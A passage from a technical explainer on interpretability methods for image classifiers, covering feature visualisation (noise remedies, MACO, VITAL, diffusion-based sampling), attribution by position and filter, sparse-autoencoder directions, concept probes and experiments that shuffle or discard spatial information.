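∂s(i)/∂x = s(i) · [ ∂a(i)/∂x − Σⱼ s(j) · ∂a(j)/∂x ]

Given a noise image, a classifier with 1,000 classes may assign each class a probability of around 0.001. The factor s(i) then shrinks the gradient a thousandfold, so the search barely changes the image. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor, leaving only the bracketed term.

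Nguyen and colleagues also favour the logarithm because it helps separate similar classes. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also score highly for "impala", because the two animals look alike. Maximising the score produces an image of anything that counts towards "hartebeest", including features that impalas share, while maximising the log-probability favours features that distinguish the two. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried a mathematically equivalent method but found it no better than maximising the probability itself. *DEXTER* (2025), a recent method that synthesises images with a text-to-image model, uses the log-probability for classes and the plain activation for hidden units.

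### Why the plain search ends in noise

Without any constraint, the search raises the activation but usually produces an image that means nothing to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like coloured static, which a version of AlexNet classified as "bell pepper". Its noise is *high-frequency*, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. In a low-frequency image, such as a clear sky, brightness changes slowly.

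These patterns are closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer, for instance from "school bus" to "ostrich". In both cases, following the gradient produces pixel patterns that never occur in photographs, and training did not teach the network to ignore them.

Researchers don't fully understand why the patterns are so fine-grained, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace an important part of the cause to layers that shrink the grid. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two windows, but pixel 4 belongs to only one. The backward pass adds up the contributions from all the windows, so every second pixel tends to get a larger gradient. In two dimensions this creates a checkerboard,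 which builds up in the image over thousands of gradient steps.

### Keeping the noise out

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies. A *total variation* penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search maximises the activation minus this penalty. Another method is to blur the image slightly in every round, which weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, partly avoids this.

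Another remedy is to move the image at random before every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A fine checkerboard activates a unit only while it lines up with the network's grid, so shifting it by a single pixel can stop it from activating the unit, but a drooping ear still activates one after the same shift. Over many steps, the changes that form the ear therefore add up, while those that form the checkerboard largely cancel.

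Their third remedy changes the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and direction. In photographs the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones. The researchers therefore searched over the waves' strengths instead of over pixels, after rescaling the waves so that all of them have equal energy in a typical photograph:

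x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w rescales them, with larger values for low frequencies, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Suppose w is 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine wave. If the activation is equally sensitive to both, the gradient with respect to z is ten times larger for the coarse wave, and each unit of change in z also changes the image ten times as much. A plain gradient step therefore changes the coarse wave 100 times as much as the fine one.

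They treated colour in a similar way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the team measured these correlations in the training set and searched over three uncorrelated mixtures of these values instead.

Fourier coordinates can represent any image, and the best possible image is the same as in pixel coordinates. They change only the path the search takes and perhaps which of many good images it finds. The researchers couldn't tell whether these coordinates merely speed up the search or also lead it to different images. Images optimised in pixel coordinates were still improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests a speed-up, but the Fourier coordinates also seemed to reduce noise when no other remedy was in use.

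These remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. It visualises directions found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a model trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the search to similar directions in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

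### Letting a generator draw the image

Smoothing and shifting improve an image locally, but they don't ensure that its parts fit together. Images for "bell pepper" made this way tend to show shiny green segments scattered across the image. This could mean that the classifier responds to glossy green skin and has never learned the shape of a whole pepper. It could also result from the search, because adding another patch of skin raises the activation more easily than arranging the patches into a pepper.

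A learned prior addresses this by restricting the search to images that a second network can draw. In a method that Nguyen and colleagues had helped develop in 2016, a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. The researchers trained G beforehand on ImageNet to produce images that look real. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

h* = arg max [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

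The penalty R keeps the code h within its usual range. Small changes to h alter many pixels in a coordinated way, so the result has natural colours and usually shows a whole object.

Newer methods use stronger generators. *DEXTER* optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, until the resulting pictures activate the chosen unit. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) train a model to arrange compressed descriptions of photographs around two centres, one for strong responses and one for weak ones. To make a new image, they move a photograph's description towards the "strong" centre and pass the result to a diffusion model, so they don't need a separate search for every image. They developed the method mainly for regions of the human brain, but it also works on units of artificial networks.

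### More than one image per unit

A search started from different noise often ends in similar images, even if the unit responds to several kinds of input. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. To measure the difference, they borrow a statistic from *style transfer*, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. With A(k, i, j) for the activation of filter k in cell (i, j), each image has a *Gram matrix* with one entry for every pair of filters:

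G(k, l) = Σᵢⱼ A(k, i, j) · A(l, i, j)

An entry is large if the two filters fire strongly in the same cells. The *diversity term* compares the matrices of all pairs of images a and b, each written out as one long list:

C = − Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation, and the C term makes the images less alike.

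On a grid of two cells, if a fur filter and an eye filter both respond with 2 in the left cell, all four entries of the matrix are 4. If a second image makes the fur filter respond with 2 on the left and the eye filter with 2 on the right, the entries are 4, 0, 0 and 4. The cosine similarity of the two lists of entries is 0.71. Moving both responses of the first image to the right cell leaves its matrix unchanged, so to satisfy the diversity term, the search has to change which filters respond together rather than just draw the same pattern elsewhere.

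Adding the diversity term corrected a plausible mistake about filter 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet. A single optimised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the filter detected the tops of dogs' heads. The images optimised with the diversity term all had fur, but some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The researchers concluded that the filter responds mostly to fur texture and checked this against the photographs that activate it. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

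Other filters are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Diverse images for filter 55 in the layer mixed4e, for example, show cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ may add details unrelated to the filter. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. Checking the images against photographs, as the researchers did with the spoon, is therefore part of the method.

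### Causes, companions and the influence of the prior

The main argument for optimising an image is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Looking only at the photographs that activate a unit most would be simpler if photographs are needed anyway, but it may not separate the two. If those photographs all show birds on branches, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. An image optimised from noise should contain a branch only if the branch raises the activation.

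Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where synthesised images revealed an error in a captioning network. The images led the network to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", but they contained only branches and no birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the caption still included a bird. Photographs with that caption would have been unlikely to expose the error, because most of them contain birds.

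A cause here is anything that raises the activation, whether or not it is part of the object. Optimised images are informative because they include causes outside the object. The dumbbell images, for example, included an arm because arms accompanied dumbbells in the training photographs and the network had learned to use them as evidence.

The argument is strongest for a search with few constraints, but such a search also produces the least legible images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the remedies on a scale from no constraint, which yields adversarial noise, to a constraint so strict that the search amounts to choosing among existing photographs. Learned priors lie near the strict end. A generator trained on thousands of images of whole dogs may draw a whole dog for a filter that responds only to fur, and the viewer can't tell which parts activate the filter. A generator trained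 on images where birds almost always appear with a branch could bring the branch back in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator would override what a classifier had learned. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels and visualised its classes with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The images had the swapped colours, so the generator had not overridden the classifier's colours. But a branch or body added by the generator would be harder to detect, because it would look natural.

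### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to produce legible images without a generator. They report that the Fourier method of 2017 fails on modern architectures however many random transformations it uses. They averaged the images it produced from a vision transformer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and found that high frequencies were far stronger than in real photographs. Favouring low frequencies delays the noise but doesn't prevent it in a deep enough network.

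Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths in advance. Each wave in an image has a *magnitude* r, its strength, and a *phase* φ, which determines where its crests fall. Shifting a picture sideways changes only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, because edges appear where the crests of many waves line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and searches over the phases alone:

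φ* = arg max E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) ], with r = the average of |F(x)| over natural images

Here i is the imaginary unit, τ is a random transformation and E_τ is the average over such transformations. MACO needs only two kinds of transformation, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the gradients at the pixels during the search and uses the result to make the less important parts of the image transparent. This produces a heat map laid over a synthesised image.

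To test whether the images show more than one network's quirks, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other classifiers. These networks correctly classified 82% to 97% of the images synthesised from a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the older Fourier method. Removing the crops and the noise raised the class score in a vision transformer from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs of the class.

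Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, later used a Fourier search and ordinary random transformations to obtain recognisable images from a ResNet and a vision transformer. Both networks produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug", although the transformer's images were diffuse and lacked clear outlines. The older approach may therefore work less well on newer networks without failing completely.

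MACO's prior is weak, since average magnitudes contain no dogs or branches, but it still limits which images MACO can produce. A filter that responds to very fine stripes might need an image with more high-frequency content than the average photograph, and MACO can't produce such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, particularly to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

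### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references are random photographs of the class or, for a hidden unit, the photograph patches that activate it most.

VITAL compares activations one filter at a time, after sorting them by size. Suppose a filter's activations are 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the synthesised image, and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference. VITAL pairs them from largest to smallest, so the target for 5 is 8, for 3 is 4 and for 1 is 2. The loss is the average squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7, and the search changes the image to reduce it. With several references, VITAL first averages their sorted lists.

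Sorting discards the positions, so VITAL requires a filter to fire as strongly and as often as it does in real photographs, but not necessarily in the same places. This discourages images that repeat one pattern throughout, because an image with forty dog noses, for example, would activate the nose filter in far too many cells. Görgün and colleagues note that their method, like competing methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

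For hidden units, the method multiplies every activation by its relevance to the unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, a unit responds to an animal's ear, and an earlier filter responds strongly to the background of the same photograph. The propagation gives the background little relevance, so the synthesised image doesn't have to reproduce it.

In the reported tests, ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, identified the class of 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs.

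Part of this advantage follows from the method itself. Any competent classifier will probably label an image as a Labrador if it copies the activation statistics of real Labradors, whether or not those statistics include what decides the class. For hidden units, VITAL also starts from real photographs, and optimisation was supposed to remove their ambiguity. Separating the bird from the branch then depends on the relevance scores, which vary with the propagation rule.

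### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue against searching for a single best image. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), the activation minus a penalty, finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an unstated assumption about what images are like. With a total variation penalty, for example, the assumption is that images are smooth.

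The most probable image can also be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur because typical sequences have about 600 heads. Optimised images can be extreme in a similar way. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the search to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimised image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

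Zhou, Luo and colleagues propose describing a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Among all distributions with a required average activation, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z(β)

where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1 the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%, and with β = 2 they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Strongly activating images grow more common as β rises, but among images with equal activation, the natural ones remain the most likely. A selection of top photographs instead imposes a cutoff, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples.

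No one can write down p for photographs, so the team uses a diffusion model in its place. At each denoising step, their sampler predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that prediction, and shifts the image slightly along that gradient. Unlike a method that searches over text prompts, this one can show features that are hard to put into words.

One test of the sampler used a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family and 100 randomly chosen features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It compared the sampler with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches over text prompts, after all three were adjusted to reach similar activations. On an automatic measure of image quality, the sampler scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. The sampler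 averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95.

The activations were similar, so strong activation doesn't require an unnatural image, at least at the level that the best real photographs reach. The result doesn't separate the unit's contribution from the diffusion model's, because the clear theme that four pictures share can include something that often appears with the feature. If birds in p usually sit on branches, most samples for a bird detector will contain branches too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. Their sampler is also slower than optimisation and needs more memory.

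## Reading a hidden layer by position or by filter

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues combine heat maps with feature images, because neither alone shows both what the network detected and whether it mattered for a particular photograph. They compute attributions for a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and they label the layer's filters with feature images that show what each one detects.

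They had two objections to pixel heat maps. First, a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, and its value changes with the photograph's brightness or contrast even when the dog in it stays the same. Asking whether a floppy ear mattered is therefore more useful than asking whether a brown pixel did. Second, a heat map covers only one class at a time and doesn't let a viewer look up what the network found at a bright spot.

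### Pictures in place of filter numbers

A hidden layer has one activation per filter at each position. A reader can't interpret a list such as "filter 143: 6.2, filter 55: 4.8", so Olah and colleagues sort the activations by size and put each filter's feature image beside its activation. They call the result a *semantic dictionary*. Many of the images resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

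"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" represents filters with images rather than words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear filters, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it. Some visual patterns have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

### Two ways to add up the same attributions

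A semantic dictionary lists everything the layer detected, whether or not it affected the class score. To estimate the effect, Olah and colleagues multiply each activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it:

attribution(c, k, i, j) = A(k, i, j) · ∂S(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

An activation of 6 with a gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 3, so removing the activation should lower the class score by about 3 points. This is an approximation, because the gradient may change as the activation falls.

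The rule produces a number for every filter at every position. Adding up the numbers over all filters at each position gives a map of places, called *spatial attribution*. Adding them up over all positions for each filter gives a ranking of filters, called *channel attribution*:

place(c, i, j) = Σₖ attribution(c, k, i, j)

filter(c, k) = Σᵢⱼ attribution(c, k, i, j)

Take a layer with two positions, left and right, and two filters, one for ears and one for fur. Three photographs have these attributions to the class "Labrador":

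| Photograph | Ear, left | Ear, right | Fur, left | Fur, right | Place totals (left, right) | Filter totals (ear, fur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

Photographs A and B have the same map of places, although the ear counted most in A and the fur counted most in B. The ear is on opposite sides in photographs A and C, but their filter rankings are the same.

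In the last layer before global average pooling, the filter totals give more information about the decision than the map does. The gradient there is w(c, k)/Z in every cell, so a filter's total is exactly w(c, k) · F(k), its term in the class score. Suppose the class "teddy bear" gives the fur filter the same weight as "Labrador" does but gives zero weight to the ear filter. Photographs A and C then both get 2 points for "teddy bear" and B gets 4, even though A and B have identical "Labrador" maps.

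Earlier layers are different because later filters can respond to how the detected parts are arranged. *Zoom In* describes a car detector in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4c that responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. A total for an earlier wheel filter would not show whether the wheels were in the right place.

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in both sums. If one filter contributes 3 points at a position and another contributes −3, the map is dark there, just as it would be if neither filter had responded.

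For the Labrador photograph, channel attribution shows that a floppy-ear filter helped the classification. When a viewer points at the filter's image, a heat map of its activations appears over the dog. Olah and colleagues consider the filter's contribution much more informative when it is shown with these locations. In the map of positions, a viewer can point at any position to see which of the 1,000 classes it supports most.

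### Grouping positions and filters

Even a ranking of filters is long, and Olah and colleagues estimate that examining all the filters with a slight effect would take hours. They therefore look for groups of filters that respond together in the same places. They write the layer as a table with one row per position p and one column per filter k, and approximate it with a few groups g:

A(p, k) ≈ Σ_g m(g, p) · v(g, k)

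For each group, m is a map of positions and v is a mixture of filters. This is *non-negative matrix factorisation*, in which no entry of m or v may be negative. If the ear and fur filters respond with 4 and 2 at one position, 2 and 1 at the next, and 0 and 0 at a third, a single group with map (2, 1, 0) and mixture (2, 1) reproduces the responses exactly.

Grouping removes more numbers when the layer is larger. Six groups would reduce the 200,704 activations of GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer to 7,320 numbers. Feature visualisation can draw each group's mixture of filters, and the group's map shows where it was active, so a viewer sees both content and location.

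Groups made from a table of activations describe what the network detected, those made from gradients describe what would change its output, and those made from attributions describe what caused its current output. Olah and colleagues used activations, which are never negative after a ReLU. Their method needs new groups for each photograph, and any small set of groups loses some information.

### Doubts about attribution

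Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative. They question, among other things, whether attribution makes sense at all when an output depends on how its inputs interact.

Suppose an output is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. If we start both at zero and raise the first to 1, the output stays at zero. Raising the second then lifts the output to 1, so the second seems to deserve all the credit. If we raise them in the opposite order, the first seems to deserve it. This is called *path-dependence*. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the actual output.

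They argue that this problem doesn't arise between adjacent layers. A unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each input contributes its activation times its weight, regardless of the order in which the inputs are added. Over longer distances, they rely on their experience that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

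The argument for adjacent layers is sound, but it covers only a single step. One of their main examples ranks filters in mixed4d, which is several layers before the output, so interactions are possible again. They offer only an impression for that distance, without measurements.

### Units with several meanings

They also doubt whether a unit has the same meaning in every photograph. Filter 55 in mixed4e clearly doesn't. Its diverse feature images show cats, foxes and cars, and *Zoom In* finds that it responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, which have no subtle property in common.

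If such a polysemantic unit ranks first, the viewer doesn't know which of its meanings mattered. The filter's heat map can help, since a bright patch over a car's bonnet makes the cat an unlikely explanation. Tracing connections between polysemantic units is harder, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

The car detector in mixed4c suggests why these units exist. It responds specifically to cars, but the next layer spreads the car information over several units that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this *superposition*. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network presumably saves units by sharing them. A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

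If a layer stores meanings as mixtures of units, an explanation should identify the mixtures that carry them. *Feature Visualization* reports that random mixtures often look meaningful, though less often than single units do, and that in 2017 its researchers had almost no idea how to choose good ones.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn the mixtures from data. The model rewrites the list x of all filters' activations at one position as

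x ≈ b + Σᵢ f(i) · d(i)

Each d(i) is a learned direction, f(i) is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant list. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises large values of f, so that only a few directions are active at once.

For example, an autoencoder could represent the activations of the cat-and-car unit, a whisker unit and a wheel unit using a cat direction, (1, 1, 0), and a car direction, (1, 0, 1). Activations of (2, 2, 0) are then 2 times the cat direction and activations of (2, 0, 2) are 2 times the car direction, although the first unit's activation is 2 in both cases. The same autoencoder runs at every position, so each direction has its own feature map, and a researcher can still add up attributions by position or by direction.

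Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Earlier researchers had found units for curves at many angles, but not all. The autoencoder found directions for several of the missing angles. It also partly split a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. Of the three main directions, two detected one curve each and the third still detected both. With a heavier penalty, the double-curve direction weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the autoencoder had simply failed to separate the curves.

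Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic count. Many learned directions may never become active, which is a practical problem. To reduce the number of inactive directions, Bozoukov (2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*) used a variant that keeps only the k strongest directions.

*SALVE* gives each direction both a synthesised image and a heat map. Its autoencoder takes as input the pooled values of a ResNet-18. Pooling removes the grid of positions, so a variant of Grad-CAM recovers them afterwards. The network classified one photograph of a church and a golf ball as "church", and an ordinary Grad-CAM map mainly marked the tower. The maps for separate directions also showed a response to the golf ball. Editing the final layer's weights to suppress the church direction changed the classification to "golf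 ball".

A tower direction in the same network was active for both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network also uses other features to recognise churches, such as stained glass. Knowing whether and where the direction was active would not have revealed this difference.

### Concept relevance propagation

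Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and normally produces a single heat map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split that map by filter. At a chosen layer, they set the relevance of every filter but one to zero, then continue backwards as usual. Because the method conserves relevance, the pixel values in the resulting map add up to that filter's share of the class score. Repeating the backward pass for each important filter gives a ranking of filters and a separate map for each.

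Achtibat and colleagues explain each filter with real photographs instead of synthesised images. They choose the photographs where the filter was most relevant to a class, because the strongest activation may come from something the network doesn't use. For one group of filters, the photographs that activated them most strongly suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant ones showed white strokes in written characters. The network was using these filters to detect watermarks on photographs of safes.

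In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heat map emphasised the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The separate maps showed filters for red spots and black eyes on the head, two filters for dots on the torso, and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture had the most relevance, probably because many weakly marked pixels across the torso add up to more than a few bright ones on the head. The brightest area therefore needn't contain the most important feature.

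Filters can respond in similar places and still have opposite effects on a classification, so a map of where they fire would not show whether they count for or against a class. Four filters in a VGG-16 network all respond to buttons or keys, and their activation maps for the same photograph partly overlap. For a photograph of a remote control, two filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while a filter for keyboard keys counted against it. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop", these effects were almost reversed.

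These are selected cases, and Achtibat and colleagues named the features by looking at the example photographs. Analysing single filters also assumes that each filter has one meaning. The method works with groups of filters too, but someone has to decide which filters belong together.

### Newer methods that report place and content

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an attribution rule by changing the network. It replaces the usual layers with *B-cos* layers, which multiply each dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and a power of 1, the dot product is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. For this input, the output equals a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for any given image, with weights that depend on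 the image.

A sparse autoencoder sits inside the network, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. The contributions of the autoencoder's directions therefore add up exactly to the class score, and the contributions of the pixels add up to each direction's activation. The network labelled one photograph of basketball "volleyball". The heat maps for the two classes didn't explain the mistake, but the directions showed that a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to both classes.

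Removing directions in order of their contribution lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order given by older importance measures, which supports the ranking by contribution. However, the explanation applies only to networks built this way, which were up to 3 percentage points less accurate than the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. Even though the contributions add up exactly, a direction may not have one clear meaning.

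Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, work with an ordinary ResNet-50. Their method has four steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden unit contributed to the highest class score.
2. Add up the contributions over all positions, which leaves one number per filter.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 photographs, and train a sparse autoencoder to find sets of filters that contribute together.
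4. Send the gradient back to the pixels through only one set of filters, to map what that set used in a given photograph.

The method ignores position while it looks for sets of filters and restores it only for display. Two sets associated with violins marked shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. Removing 2% of a layer's filters, chosen from the sets for "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider but left other classes largely unaffected.

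Melander and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on activations for comparison. The sets it found were less closely tied to particular classes and less effective for removing a class than those found from contributions. Adding up contributions across positions loses information in early layers, where filters with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones that partly cancel them.

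### When the name of a direction is wrong

Researchers can also look for a direction that matches a concept they have named in advance. For example, they train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to separate photographs with and without a horse by their activations in a hidden layer. The probe's weights are the "horse" direction. *ConEx* (2026) averages such a direction over positions to get one weight per filter, and uses these weights to map where the concept appears in a new image.

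A probe can do well without having learned the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on a ResNet-50. For each concept, they collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to recognise those photographs. The second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. Most of the normal probes' accuracy could therefore come from things that accompany the concept, such as roads for "car".

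Predicting the right concepts doesn't ensure that a network locates them correctly either. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tests networks that score a list of named concepts and compute the class from those scores. Some predicted the concepts accurately, but only a modest share of their heat maps fell on the corresponding parts of the object. The ranking of six such networks also depended on the attribution method used to draw the maps. On one set of images, the rankings from two methods had a correlation of −0.26.

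A map of positions can still show that a direction has been given the wrong name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues multiplied the "building" direction by the activations at each position and summed over the filters to map which positions contributed to the probe's decision. The map often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph instead of the building. They suspect that the probe was responding to sky as a sign of an outdoor scene. Probes that used the same weight for a filter at every position were much less prone to this.

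## Experiments that scramble or discard position

Shuffling the cells of the two-by-two class activation map in the earlier example changes the heat map but leaves the class score at 0.75, because global average pooling gives the same result wherever the active cell is in the last layer. Position in earlier layers can still affect the score. To test this, researchers have shuffled or discarded position in those layers and measured how much accuracy the classifier loses.

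### Shuffling AlexNet's hidden layers

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) took the activations of one layer at a time from a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier to recognise 20 kinds of object from them. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of about 10,000.

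They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the test photographs are ranked by the classifier's score, and the average precision is 100 if every photograph that contains the class ranks above every one that doesn't. The mAP is the mean of these values over the 20 classes.

They altered the activations in three ways before training the linear classifier:

- **Shuffling** moves the cells of the grid to random places, in a new order for every photograph. All the filters' responses in a cell move together.
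- **Taking the maximum** keeps only each filter's largest activation.
- **Binarising** replaces every positive activation with 1, which preserves which filters fired and where, but not how strongly.

| Convolutional layer | Intact | Shuffled | One maximum per filter | Binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.0 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 47.2 |
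| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 |

In the fifth layer, keeping one maximum per filter lowered performance by only 3.1 points. The same change on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, lowered accuracy only from 43.2% to 41.5%, so a small number of classes doesn't explain the result. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the information needed for classification lies in which filters fired, not necessarily in where they fired.

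They also conclude that position matters more in early layers, since shuffling the first layer lowered its score of 25.1 by 10 points. The results with maxima cast doubt on this, because taking the maximum discards position just as thoroughly, yet it did not lower the score in the first layer and raised it in the third and fourth. The loss from shuffling probably has another cause. If a filter's responses can land in any cell, no cell is more informative than another, so a linear classifier can do little more than add the responses up. For a filter that detects edges, the total over a photograph may be less informative than the maximum.

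The first-layer result also doesn't show that AlexNet itself can ignore how edges are arranged. A linear classifier can't respond to combinations of edges, but AlexNet's later filters can, and they turn the same first-layer activations into features that score 65.6. The experiment tests the active cell and how the active cells of one layer are arranged. It doesn't undo any arrangement that the filters up to that layer have already detected.

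Binarising lowered the score by 4.8 points in the fifth convolutional layer, more than discarding position did, so how strongly the filters fired there mattered at least as much as where they fired. Agrawal and colleagues describe the loss from binarising as negligible, but this is true only of the fully connected layers, where the score fell from 71.7 to 71.5 in one and from 74.1 to 73.7 in the other.

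The result was very different for object detection, in which the system must also draw a box around each object. Keeping only one maximum per filter lowered the mAP from 47.6 to 25.4, while binarising lowered it only to 45.7. The fifth layer thus contains useful information about position, but naming the object requires little of it.

The team also counted how many of the fifth layer's 256 filters are needed to recognise each class, using each filter's maximum activation. For each class, they ranked the filters by their weight in a linear classifier and trained new classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. One filter was enough to reach half of the full performance on "person", and two were enough for "cat". Reaching 90% took 15 filters for "person", 20 for "cat" and 100 each for "cow" and "sofa". Most classes needed around 30 to 40. An explanation that names only the most important filter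 may therefore leave out most of the evidence, even if where that filter responds doesn't matter.

### What a network can do without and what it uses

Agrawal and colleagues trained a new classifier for each alteration, so their results measure the information available in a layer. AlexNet's own fully connected layers might still depend on position, even though a new classifier can work without it.

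Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, tested whole networks. They shuffled each feature map separately and in a new random order every time, so that even the responses of different filters to the same place no longer lined up. For comparison, they also shuffled the order of the filters while leaving every feature map intact. In the main experiment, they applied this to the last 30% of the convolutional layers in VGG-16, which classified small photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes:

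| During training | During testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
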